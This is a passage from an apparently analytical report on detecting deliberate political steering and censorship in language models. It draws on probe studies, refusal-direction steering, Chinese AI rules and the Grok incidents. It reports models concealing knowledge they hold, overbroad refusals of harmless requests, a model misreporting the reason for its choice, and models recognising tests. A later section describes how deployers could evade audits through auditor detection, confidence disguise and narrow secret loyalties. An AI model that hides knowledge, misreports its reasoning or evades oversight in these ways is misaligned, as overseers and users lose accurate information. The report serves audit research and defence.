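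w = average of [x(correct option) − mean of x(wrong options)]

On a new question, the model seems to recognize the option with the largest x · w. The method therefore identifies the hidden answer, while an ordinary falsehood probe only flags a falsehood.

With four options, guessing would be right 25% of the time. When a prompt told eight models to conceal what they knew, the method found the right option in 70% to 87% of cases, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models couldn't answer. In a model trained to give wrong answers unless a trigger was present, it found the right option in 85% of cases. After unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge, it did no better than on questions the models couldn't answer. An auditor needs this distinction between concealed and removed knowledge, although Dingeto accepts that further training can bring some unlearned material back.

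The direction also affects the model's choices. When Dingeto added it to the activations of a wrong option, one model chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

An automatic detector is harder to build. Dingeto's detector compares the option a model recognizes with the one it gives, to distinguish answers it conceals from answers it doesn't know. Its AUROC was 0.72 to 0.89 on three models, compared with 0.65 to 0.86 for behavioural signs alone, which did slightly better than the detector on one model. The detector needs a copy of the model from before the suspected change, which outsiders have only if the developer released one.

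Dingeto tested general knowledge and hazardous science, but political questions may be harder. For example, if a model's training data contains both an official and an independent explanation of a dam failure thousands of times, the model may recognize both.

### Directions for refusal and for cut-off reasoning

Researchers can also look for the part of a model that produces a refusal. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) scored prompts from −1 (the model complies) to 1 (it refuses), then took the difference between the average activations for prompts the model refused and those it complied with. A new prompt's position along this direction predicted fairly well whether the model would refuse it. In Gemma-2B, pushing the activations towards compliance lowered the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 94% to 2%. Pushing them the other way made the model refuse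 almost everything, including harmless requests. The direction therefore helps cause refusals, but it is not specific to politics.

Cyberey and Evans found a separate direction for the cut-off reasoning that Rager and colleagues had noticed in DeepSeek-R1. In three smaller models trained on R1's output, the reasoning section was empty for 60% to 75% of politically sensitive prompts, but for about 5% or less of harmful and harmless ones. The new direction tracked the cut-off reasoning more closely than the refusal direction tracked refusals. When the researchers steered against it, one model explained why the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests are a taboo subject in China.

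The same model's answers on Taiwan show the limits of this method. The model supported the official One-China principle without any push, called the issue complex with a moderate push, and recognized Taiwan as an independent nation with a stronger one. The experiment gives no reason to treat any one of these answers as the model's real view, so an auditor should use such interventions only to recover checkable facts.

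People also often mistake a model's recognition of a sensitive topic for evidence of a rule. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes on nine open models to distinguish 24 prompts on subjects sensitive in China from 24 controls. The probes were right every time, but so were probes that distinguished food from technology and probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. With thousands of activations and only 48 prompts, some combination of weights will fit any labels.

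To solve this, Frank trained the probe on five subjects and tested it on a sixth. Accuracy was 94% to 100% in the eight models tested, while shuffled labels gave about 50% in similar tests on held-out prompts. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) reports a similar result. So the models represent political sensitivity in general, even Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which has no obvious reason to follow Chinese content rules. Yi-1.5-9B, a Chinese model, also recognized the topics but never refused to discuss them in English. Models apparently often recognize sensitive topics, whether or not they follow a policy for handling them.

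Frank removed the direction from four models to test whether it affects their answers. Across three of them, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32 and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4, though Frank concludes that these models then answered accurately. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, began to invent history and sometimes described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen. False answers after such a removal don't prove that a model never knew the facts, because the removal may have damaged its knowledge.

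### Not knowing and not telling

Refusals from ignorance and refusals for safety often sound alike. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares them in six models, using 213 sets of four matched prompts. In each set, one prompt is a request for information the model can't have, such as an invented person's phone number, and another is a request for information it shouldn't give, such as a real person's private number. Each of these is paired with a similarly worded control that the model can safely answer.

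For each kind of refusal, the researchers subtracted the control's activations from the refused prompt's and averaged the differences. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. By this measure, most of what happens inside a model when it refuses is the same for both reasons.

Probes trained to recognize safety refusals were right on 80% to 86% of the prompts about ignorance, about as often as on safety prompts. Probes trained on refusals from ignorance did much worse on safety prompts, where they were right only 58% to 63% of the time. A positive result from a detector trained on safety refusals therefore doesn't show an auditor that the model is withholding something, because the detector responds to ignorance almost equally well.

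The two kinds separated clearly only in the last layers, where ignorance was associated with words about availability and uncertainty, and safety with words such as "illegal" and "privacy". In principle, an auditor could check which pattern appears when a model says it has no information about a minister. The safety pattern would make that claim suspect. However, Son and colleagues tested no political refusals, and they kept only sets in which all six models behaved as intended, so borderline cases may look different.

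Other evidence suggests that models represent knowledge and refusal separately. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that Galeone and colleagues found the direction for recognizing a subject to be at right angles to the direction for refusing questions about it. This is weak evidence, for the same reason as Miao and Ungar's similar result on accuracy and stated confidence.

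### From hidden knowledge to policy

There is strong evidence that the Chinese models have learned facts that their answers contradict. Concluding that somebody trained them to lie requires more evidence, because a model can leave facts out of its answers for other reasons.

The model may have learned both accounts from its training data. Suppose 80% of the texts about an event give the official version and 20% give the facts, and the model's answers follow the same proportions. The chance that the facts appear at least once in ten answers is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, but most of the answers will usually give the official version. Training the model to sound more like an independent source could then reverse the balance and "recover" the facts, even though no one had made the model hide them. Under one of the definitions of belief that Hollinsworth and colleagues use, a model believes anything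 it must have absorbed to predict its training text well, so this model would believe both accounts. This explanation seems less likely for the published examples of the 90 questions, because they are in English and English texts about Tiananmen are presumably much less one-sided.

Models also fail to express some facts that nobody is trying to hide. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared how well three models' internals ranked possible answers with how well their outputs did. The internals showed about 40% more knowledge on average. On 9% of the questions, the internals ranked the right answer above every wrong one, yet the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Some of the facts recovered from Qwen may likewise have gone unexpressed without anyone trying to hide them.

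The 90 questions cover subjects on which Qwen3-32B tends to make false statements. A question with four false answers and one accurate one could average 20 and stay in the set, while one the model always refused would average 50 and be excluded. The results are therefore weak evidence about subjects it always refuses, and they can't be used to estimate how much the models hide about Chinese politics in general.

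Training on ordinary chat examples also made the models more honest. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* suggests that this may have undone some of the censorship training, or that ordinary examples may encourage honesty. But the training no longer helped when DeepSeek's model rewrote the answers to the same chat questions. The researchers suggest that the original examples, written by a Western model, may have passed on non-Chinese values. Such values can't explain the rise from 26.5% to 73.2%, because the honesty examples used there came from Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model. The loss of the effect with DeepSeek's answers does suggest that whether a model states a fact can depend on who wrote the answers it was last trained on.

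A model from one American company supplied the reference facts, and a model from another checked them. The instructions for the first stage were to extract only claims that China would probably censor. Many of the facts are well documented, but some are interpretations, such as the claim that the lack of an investigation in Hong Kong "further entrenched public suspicion". A higher score reflects closer agreement with GPT-4.1-mini as well as greater accuracy.

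The argument would be stronger if independent historians compiled the facts from documents and included plausible but false accusations against the same government. If a retrained model states many of the false accusations too, it has become more critical and is partly guessing. The auditor could also apply the same methods to matched facts about other governments, as a control. Suppose, hypothetically, that the model states 75% of both sets after further training, but its usual answers give 65% of the control facts and only 30% of those about the government in question. The model then appears to know both sets about equally well but to state one much less often. Neither a general gap between what the model knows and what it states nor thin training data would explain that difference. One-sided training data still could, so the auditor would also want to test the base model.

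If an auditor finds no hidden knowledge, the developer may still have steered the model. A developer who removes every report about a dam failure from the training data leaves nothing for a probe to find. Rules in a system prompt or an output filter don't change the weights, so an auditor who receives only the weights will miss them.

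## How can deliberate policy be told apart from the influence of training data?

A model can give a false or evasive answer about a government even if nobody decided how it should treat that government. Auditors can help locate the cause by changing one thing at a time, such as the language of the question, the topic or the stage of training. But proof that someone intended the answer usually has to come from documents, such as a law, a published system prompt or a company's own explanation.

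### Rival causes of the same anomaly

Each of the following can produce the kind of anomaly that an audit would flag:

- One-sided source text: most of the training documents repeat one account, or censors deleted the other account before anyone collected the documents.
- Raters' preferences: the people who rated the model's answers during training liked caution, or a certain tone, on some subjects.
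- General safety training: a broad rule against violence or lawbreaking also catches political questions.
- Weak capability: the model knows little about the topic, so it declines or makes something up.
- Inheritance: the model learned from another model's answers and picked up that model's rules, as Llama did when Arbabi and Kerschbaum trained it on DeepSeek's replies.

General safety training can create a pattern that looks very political. For example, in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for material criticizing leaders and governments. Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026) reports that the models refused 34% of requests about five countries that restrict such criticism, including China, Thailand and Saudi Arabia, but only 14% of requests about five freer countries.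 Gemini 3 Pro refused four of five requests for protest flyers about Thailand's king and all five about Cambodia's, and its reasoning nearly always cited criminal law or laws against insulting the monarch.

The researchers sent these requests from Australia, where Thai law doesn't apply. Google may have no policy on the Thai king. A general rule against helping people break the law would be enough to explain the refusals, if the model applied it without considering where the user was. DCN, a network concerned with digital constitutionalism, lists biased training data, interacting safety measures and poor checking by the developers as possible explanations. An auditor could test the legal explanation by asking for a flyer about an invented kingdom with the same law. If the model refuses that too, it is probably not protecting a particular monarch.

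The table suggests one test for each cause.

| Rival cause | Test | Result that counts against the cause |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided source text | Compare the base model with the chat model | The base model states the facts and the chat model doesn't |
| Raters' preferences | Ask about equally heated disputes elsewhere | The model answers those plainly |
| General safety training | Ask for something harmless on the same topic | The model still refuses |
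| Weak capability | Ask about equally obscure facts elsewhere | The model knows those facts |
| Inheritance | Ask the model whose answers it learned from | That model answers normally |

None of these results is conclusive, and the first cause overlaps with steering, because a developer can make the source text one-sided on purpose.

### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu tried to separate the effect of Chinese regulation from such causes. They asked four Chinese models and five others to describe 145 people, events, organizations and laws. They drew the questions from events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They put each question to each model in 100 separate conversations, shuffling the order each time, but could not collect all 100 at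 every setting for Baidu's Ernie Bot.

The table gives refusal rates for questions in Chinese. GPT-4 and the ordinary Llama 2 also stayed within the range of the other non-Chinese models.

| Model | Year tested | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Llama 2, "uncensored" version | 2023 | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 0% |
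| GPT-4o | 2025 | 0% |

The gap is large, but the comparison covers few developers. If nationality made no difference, the chance of the four Chinese models taking the top four of nine places would be 1 in 126. However, all five non-Chinese models are from OpenAI or derive from Meta's Llama 2. Counting each developer once leaves four Chinese developers and two American ones, which raises the chance to 1 in 15.

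Pan and Xu detected refusals by searching short replies for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot". This method agreed with human and model judgments more than 90% of the time. The phrases also include "I do not know", so an honest admission of ignorance about a 2013 protest in the village of Pantu, for example, would count as a refusal.

The other two measures show a less consistent difference. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within that range, at about 8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, averaging about 360 characters compared with about 510 for the others, according to the supplement's figures with refusals removed. Most of that difference comes from GPT-4o, and without it the others averaged about 390.

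Some inaccurate answers look more like policy than others. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China described him that way, then added a reminder that everyone should obey the law. Another answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. That could be a way of hiding the truth, but weak models also make up biographies for people they know little about.

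### What three contrasts exclude

Pan and Xu first compared refusals in Chinese and English. If censored Chinese text caused the refusals, a model should refuse more in Chinese than in English, where it can draw on uncensored sources. All the models did refuse more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models. Censored Chinese text is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. It may still explain some of it, because a model that learned to decline a subject in Chinese could also decline it in English.

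The second contrast used 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as China's charity law, the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and the country's leaders. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, so general caution, poor engineering and different commercial aims cannot fully explain their refusals. If BaiChuan's 60% refusal rate were due to its being a weak model, it should have refused about 60% of these questions too.

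This contrast does less to rule out gaps in the training data. Pan and Xu chose the 30 less sensitive topics using their own judgment, then checked that Baidu, a censored search engine, returned information about each one. The Chinese web therefore covers all 30, while censors have removed much of what it once contained about the other topics. A model that declined questions on topics it had read little about would also refuse less often on these 30. A better control would be topics that are just as obscure as the sensitive ones but not sensitive, such as a minor factory fire or a forgotten provincial regulation.

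The third contrast compared models from before and after China's rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. The earlier version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested refused 10% of the questions, while the later Chinese models refused 32% to 60%. Non-Chinese models showed little difference between the two periods, so a worldwide trend towards more cautious models doesn't explain the rise. But ChatGLM is the only earlier Chinese model, and any one of four models has a 1 in 4 chance of ranking lowest by luck. Pan and Xu also suggest that ChatGLM's academic origins may explain its low rate.

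The study is observational and, by its own account, "does not establish a causal linkage" between the regulations and the refusals. Its narrower conclusion, that the alternatives cannot account for the full difference, seems right. Together, the contrasts make regulation the most plausible main cause, but they can't show how much of the 60% or the 36% it explains.

### State media in the training data

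The *Nature* study by Waight and colleagues shows how much influence training data alone can have. They matched 1.64% of Chinese-language web documents, about 3.1 million, to state news. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*. The rest had spread to other web pages, so a developer who blocked every official site would still collect most of this text, and a model could learn official phrases from pages with no visible connection to the state.

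The researchers also tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They further trained Llama 2 13B, whose original training data contained very little Chinese state media, on 6,400 scripted news documents. When asked in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions, the retrained model gave a more favorable answer than the original in nearly 80% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected if the training had no effect. Training on unscripted Chinese news had a smaller effect, and training on general Chinese web text had the smallest. After training on 64,000 scripted examples, the model described China as democratic, while the original had called it an autocracy.

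Because the researchers changed the data themselves, their results are much better evidence of causation than a comparison of finished models. However, they trained the model on thousands of documents of one kind at the end of its training, whereas in ordinary training such documents are scattered among billions of others.

Waight and colleagues looked for the same effect in commercial models by comparing each model's answers in Chinese and English. Nine people who didn't know the original language of each answer judged the Chinese one more favorable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. On questions that weren't about China, the rate was no different from chance. In a test of 37 countries, models described governments more favorably in the local language where the press was less free. This last result is a correlation, and could be explained by other differences between countries, such as wealth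 or how widely their languages are used.

The two studies' results are compatible because one measures how favorable answers are to China and the other measures how often models refuse to answer. Versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were more favorable to China in Chinese 72.6% and 84% of the time, respectively, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o refused none of Pan and Xu's questions. One-sided training text apparently made these models' answers friendlier to China without making them refuse. News articles contain official claims but seldom contain anything like "I cannot answer that", so a high refusal rate is stronger evidence of later training or a filter than favorable answers are.

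Results from newer models are harder to interpret. Messing (2026), a co-author of the *Nature* study, used a language model to compare answers from nine current models, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's were the most favorable to China in both Chinese and English. Chinese state text alone should produce a weaker slant in English, though in the retraining experiment its effect did carry over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. DeepSeek may also have trained on a larger share of Chinese text than other developers did, so the model's slant in English could come from its training data, the company's policy or both.

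Margaret Roberts, another of the study's authors, cautions that the results are not evidence that AI companies wanted to please these governments.

### Comparing versions of one model

An auditor with both the base model and the chat model made from it can check whether the anomaly was there before the later training. Base models continue text instead of answering questions, so the auditor might supply the opening of an encyclopedia entry and see which facts follow. Suppose the base model gives the key facts for 70% of banned protests and 75% of similar protests elsewhere, while the chat model gives them for 20% and 72%. The rate falls by 50 points for the banned protests and 3 for the others, so the extra 47 points must come from something specific to the banned protests that happened after base training.

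This excludes one-sided source text as the main cause, but not raters' preferences, safety training or inherited answers, which all enter during later training. Rager and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that the original Llama 3.3 did not refuse topics that DeepSeek's version refused. That version was trained on DeepSeek's answers, so inheritance explains the refusals well, but the comparison can't show whether DeepSeek's engineers meant to pass them on.

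If the base model already leaves out the facts, the cause is the source text or how the developer selected it. Only records of that selection would show whether the developer deliberately removed documents about the protests.

Changing only the system prompt gives a cleaner comparison, because the weights stay the same. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes a test in which reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using system prompts from different times. With the 16 May 2025 prompt, Grok did not answer whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of "neutral statistics". With the early July prompt, which told it to be "politically incorrect", it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

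By 11 July, the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A business version without these instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Training data can't explain why the same model answers differently under two prompts, although the reporters could not be sure their reconstruction exactly matched the public chatbot.

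The order of events also helps to show intent. In June, a user complained about Grok's statement that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier, which several studies support. Elon Musk, xAI's owner, said Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. The prompt and the answers then changed in the direction he had asked for. An audit that found this shift in the answers would not have shown the reason for it without other evidence.

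### Laws and published prompts

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, issued in 2023, are the clearest legal evidence that developers have to restrict political content. According to Pan and Xu, Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Companies must also use lawful training data and prevent illegal content by screening outputs and retraining models. Article 17 requires services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. In 2024, 238 services completed this process. Article 21 sets out penalties under existing laws.

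A law shows that a company had a duty and a motive, but not that it obeyed or that obeying produced a particular answer. Reports of enforcement are more informative. Between April and July 2025, the CAC ran a campaign against the "abuse" of AI. By its own account, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for collecting web pages, while 360 and DeepInsight Technology improved the systems that block politically sensitive and pornographic content. The regulator might exaggerate its success, but it has little reason to invent this kind of intervention. The campaign can't explain BaiChuan's 60% refusal rate, however, because Pan and Xu measured it on a version from 2023.

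BaiChuan's case also shows that policy sometimes works through training data. A developer that drops sources because a regulator requires it is steering the model.

A published system prompt is more specific than a law because it can contain the rule itself, but an auditor has to know that the list of published prompts is complete. The programmer Simon Willison notes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025) that xAI blamed an offensive episode in July 2025 on a line that did not appear in the history of its published prompts, which the company updated by hand. A rule's absence from such a list is therefore weak evidence that the rule didn't exist.

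Apparent secrecy can also have a mundane explanation. One user reported that Grok 4 Heavy refused to show its system prompt and answered yes when asked if it had instructions not to. Willison later added that a display fault might be the cause, or that the model might have found the ordinary Grok prompt through a web search.

A chatbot's statements about its own instructions are weaker evidence than either kind of document. When asked whether it had ever been told to ignore critics of Musk, Grok first denied it and then called the episode "a blip". The denial was false, and the admission may have come from news reports that the model had looked up.

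### Would confidence tests have caught the Grok incidents?

xAI's explanations of three incidents in 2025 make them useful test cases, because the company confirmed that a change on its side had caused the abnormal answers.

In February, users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that the company removed it once people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

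Jones (2025), in *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?*, gives Grok's answers before and after that change when asked to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X, Musk's social network. With the instruction in place, Grok replied that it didn't have enough current data to name one definitively, but called Musk "a notable contender". After the change, it answered simply "Elon Musk".

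Comparing Grok's hedging on the two dates might have caught this, but comparing its answers with the evidence probably wouldn't have, because there is no agreed answer and the hedged reply may well be the better calibrated one. The instruction to ignore critical sources also left Grok with less evidence, so its hedging may have matched its internal confidence. Asking the question repeatedly would also have been essential, because Nolan's magazine, *Fortune*, tried the same prompts and got a third answer, that Musk amplifies disinformation but is "not the top dog".

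On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, video games or a streaming service. According to Newsday (2025), xAI said that an employee's unauthorized change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The computer scientist Jen Golbeck had already inferred that someone had hard-coded the response, because chatbot answers normally vary, but these replies kept making nearly identical points.

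Grok hedged its answers, calling the claim "highly controversial" and reporting what "some argue". A test of overconfidence would have missed the steering, while a test for unusual repetition, such as RAVEN, would have had a good chance of catching it. Anyone reading the answers could see the problem because they had nothing to do with the questions. If the rule had applied only to questions about South Africa, the hedged answers would have looked much more like ordinary caution.

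The best case for a confidence test comes from the same week. Grok gave the figure of about six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, then said it was "skeptical" of that figure without primary evidence (PolitiFact, 2025). The figure is one of the best-documented facts in modern history, so a test using settled historical questions would very likely have flagged such heavy doubt about it.

The cause of the anomaly is less clear. Grok attributed its answer to the unauthorized change of 14 May, according to The Independent (2025), but that is only the chatbot's own account. The prompt that xAI published on 15 May also told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. A general instruction like this, though deliberate, could make a model doubt the Holocaust death toll even if its author never considered that topic.

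In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update on 7 July had brought old instructions back into use. The company removed and varied parts of the instructions and identified three that caused the behaviour, including one that told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and another that told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. This experiment is strong evidence of what caused the replies, but only xAI could run it. Comparing Grok's confidence with the evidence would have added little, because the problem with the replies was already obvious.

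The July update was live for 16 hours. An audit at one random moment in a 30-day month has about a 2% chance (16/720) of falling within a period that long. A daily audit has a 67% chance.

In February and May, xAI blamed an employee for the changes to Grok. If that is true, the changes were deliberate but were not company policy. Outsiders could not have told the difference from Grok's answers, which would have been the same if Musk had ordered the changes.

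A model can even favor its owner without being told to. In a later post, Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of why Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views when a user asked what it thought. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but was made by xAI, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. An auditor who saw only the answers could easily conclude that someone had told Grok to agree with Musk.

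### From a flag to a probability

Suppose somebody has steered a model on 5% of the topics in an audit. The test detects 80% of these topics and raises a false alarm on 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 topics, it flags 40 of the 50 steered ones and 95 of the 950 others. The chance that a flagged topic is steered is therefore

40/(40 + 95) ≈ 30%

A flag raises the odds of steering from 1:19 to 8:19, a factor of 0.80/0.10 = 8. Most flags are still false alarms because unsteered topics are much more common.

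A second test can improve on this. Suppose it detects 60% of steered topics and has the same 10% false-alarm rate, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 6. If the two tests are independent, the second one flags 24 of the 40 steered topics and about 9.5 of the 95 false alarms. The chance of steering rises to

24/(24 + 9.5) ≈ 72%

Independence here means that, among unsteered topics, a false alarm on the first test doesn't make one on the second more likely. A shared cause breaks this assumption. Suppose the training data contains very little about 100 of the 950 unsteered topics, and each test raises a false alarm on 70 of those 100 but on only 25 of the other 850. Each test still raises 95 false alarms, or 10%, so it looks as good as before.

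But the false alarms now fall on the same topics. Of the 100 poorly covered topics, both tests flag 100 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 49. Of the other 850, they both flag fewer than one. The chance of steering after two flags is

24/(24 + 49.7) ≈ 33%

The second test raises the probability by only 3 points, from 30% to 33%. Its effective likelihood ratio is about 1.15 instead of 6, because it mostly detects the model's limited knowledge of the topic again. Even if all 30 steered topics it detects were among the 40 already flagged, the probability would be only about 38%.

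Many of the tests in an audit probably share causes. Thin training data can make a model overconfident, change how much it hedges and make it refuse more often, so flags on all three may be little stronger evidence than a flag on one. A second test adds more evidence when it would mislead for a different reason. For example, an auditor can keep the training data fixed by running the same weights on another company's servers or by changing only the system prompt. Finding knowledge in the activations that the model doesn't express is also evidence against simple ignorance, but not against conflicting sources in the training data.

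Documents can change the starting probability of deliberate policy. If a law requires developers to restrict a subject and a regulator enforces it, an auditor might reasonably start at 50% instead of 5%. The first flag then raises the probability to 8/9, or about 89%. The auditor can't also count the law as confirmation of this result, having already used it to set the starting probability.

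## How could a deployer defeat these tests, and how can audits be made harder to defeat?

A test that catches most steered topics may catch far fewer once deployers learn how it works. In the earlier example of 1,000 topics, about 30% of the first test's flags were correct. If evasion halves the number of steered topics the test catches, that share falls to 17%, and the absence of a flag becomes weaker evidence that a topic was not steered.

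Deployers could treat suspected auditors differently, make the model's confidence look normal, steer through selection and emphasis, or steer only in narrow circumstances. Each method defeats some tests but not others and has drawbacks for the deployer.

### Answering suspected auditors differently

A deployer that recognizes an auditor's questions can answer them honestly and keep steering everyone else. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a precedent in advertising. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators typed into its public Ad Library to find scam ads. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the ads it found, instead of filtering out scams systematically.

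Handwritten tests are often easy to recognize. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that models remarked on being in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from traditional tests, but in only 0.018% of ordinary traffic. These were safety tests, and the models themselves noticed them, but a deployer's software could presumably pick out the same questions. Two hundred matched questions about one government would also stand out if they all came from one account.

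Auditors can also test the wrong product without anyone deceiving them. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the chat interface and through the API, the service for developers. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Adding publicly circulated system prompts and changing the sampling settings did not reliably remove the difference. The gap could be innocent, because the two routes may not run exactly the same model. Even so, an audit through the API can easily miss a rule that applies only in the app.

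Any test that the deployer recognizes can fail, whether it measures confidence, refusals or distance from peer models. Asking the same questions from ordinary accounts in the product people use still works. If those answers differ from the ones given in a declared audit, ignorance and slanted training data are poor explanations, provided the accounts, versions and settings match and the simulated users look alike.

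This evasion reduces the deployer's influence, because every user it mistakes for an auditor gets an honest answer. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar tradeoff for providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model. To pass the test, a provider had to serve the genuine model for about 40% of requests in one case and 50% in another. A deployer that can't tell who is auditing it would probably also have to answer honestly much of the time.

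### Making expressed confidence look normal

A deployer can change a model's stated confidence without changing its answers. Miao and Ungar did this by pushing a model's activations along a direction associated with stated confidence. They could move Llama 3.1 8B's average confidence on mathematics problems from its normal 45% to anywhere between 18% and 86%. In this test, the model solved the problems and rated its confidence separately. When it did both in one reply, stronger pushes also reduced its accuracy.

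A deployer could use such a method to defeat the double comparison. In the worked example, lowering the target's confidence on the suspect topic from 90% to 70% would give the target a 10-point gap on both sets of questions, reducing D from 20 points to zero.

The target's accuracy would still be 15 points lower on the suspect topic, while the peer's is only 4 points lower. Auditors should therefore report accuracy as well as the gap. The disguise presumably also makes the steering less effective, because a false claim stated with 70% confidence is less persuasive than one stated with 90% confidence.

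White-box access may also help. Miao and Ungar's probe for accuracy used a different direction from the one that controls stated confidence, so changing the stated confidence doesn't necessarily remove the internal signal. But they tested ordinary questions, and nobody knows how well such a probe works on a topic that someone has steered.

### Steering by selection and emphasis

A deployer can leave a one-sided impression without making any false claims. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 model configurations on 160 invented scenarios, each with three facts in favor of a decision and three against. The models summarized the facts once under neutral instructions and once for an institution with a goal, such as encouraging people to invest.

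The goal hardly affected which facts the models included. Even in the worst case, Llama 3.1 8B, the imbalance grew by only about one fact in every eleven scenarios. The order and wording changed more. In DeepSeek v4 with reasoning, the share of fact pairs led by the favorable fact rose by 17 percentage points, and the wording moved towards the goal by 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. Fact-checking would find no errors in most of these summaries, and comparing the summaries with a list of expected facts would reveal few omissions.

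The comparison with a neutral version still works, but an auditor can't switch off a deployer's hidden goal. The auditor can instead give the model the same six facts twice, once about the suspected beneficiary and once about a rival, and compare the order, space and wording each receives. Camargo suggests a similar test for brands: asking the model to compare A with B, then B with A, and checking whether the same brand keeps winning.

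Asking a model to argue both sides can miss this kind of steering. In *Advising or Convincing?*, all six models argued either side of contested questions at nearly full strength, but their advice on the same questions often leaned towards the side they had chosen when forced to pick. An auditor should therefore test advice as well as advocacy. Access to activations also helped. One open model followed users' political leanings almost perfectly, but a probe still identified the model's own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. These results do not show that the developers chose those sides.

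Asking the model whether something influenced its answer is less useful. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes cases in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it chose an option out of preference, then suggested in its reply that the choice was random.

Direct factual questions can also miss an effect on later decisions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), models that had learned false facts sometimes answered a direct question correctly but still made choices that favored the false answer. Auditors should therefore include tasks that require the model to use the fact.

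Keeping to the truth can make steering much less effective. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. When the model argued for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate experiment, where the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.55 points, and the share of clearly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

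This probably overstates how much many deployers would lose. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so little true evidence supported them. A company that promotes one side of a real dispute has far more true evidence to choose from.

### Acting only in narrow circumstances

A deployer can also hide a rule by applying it only to certain users, subjects or situations. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments (*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, 2026), auditors who could only query the model found almost nothing unless they knew whom it favored, but screening the training data revealed suspicious examples.

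Broad surveys fail to catch steering that happens only under certain conditions, because they rarely include those conditions. If a rule affects one in 1,000 conversations, a random sample of 200 has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of including at least one affected conversation, and the auditor would still have to notice it. Inspecting activations can fail for the same reason, as it did with the model that promoted a cloud company only to business customers.

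A specific lead helps an auditor more than a larger survey would. The auditor can use a user's complaint, a leaked instruction or a law to work out which conditions to recreate, and records of training or serving may contain the rule itself. The rule in this example affects only 1,000 of every million conversations, which limits the deployer's reach, but that may not matter much if those users are the ones the deployer wants to influence.

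### Adjusting word probabilities while the model writes

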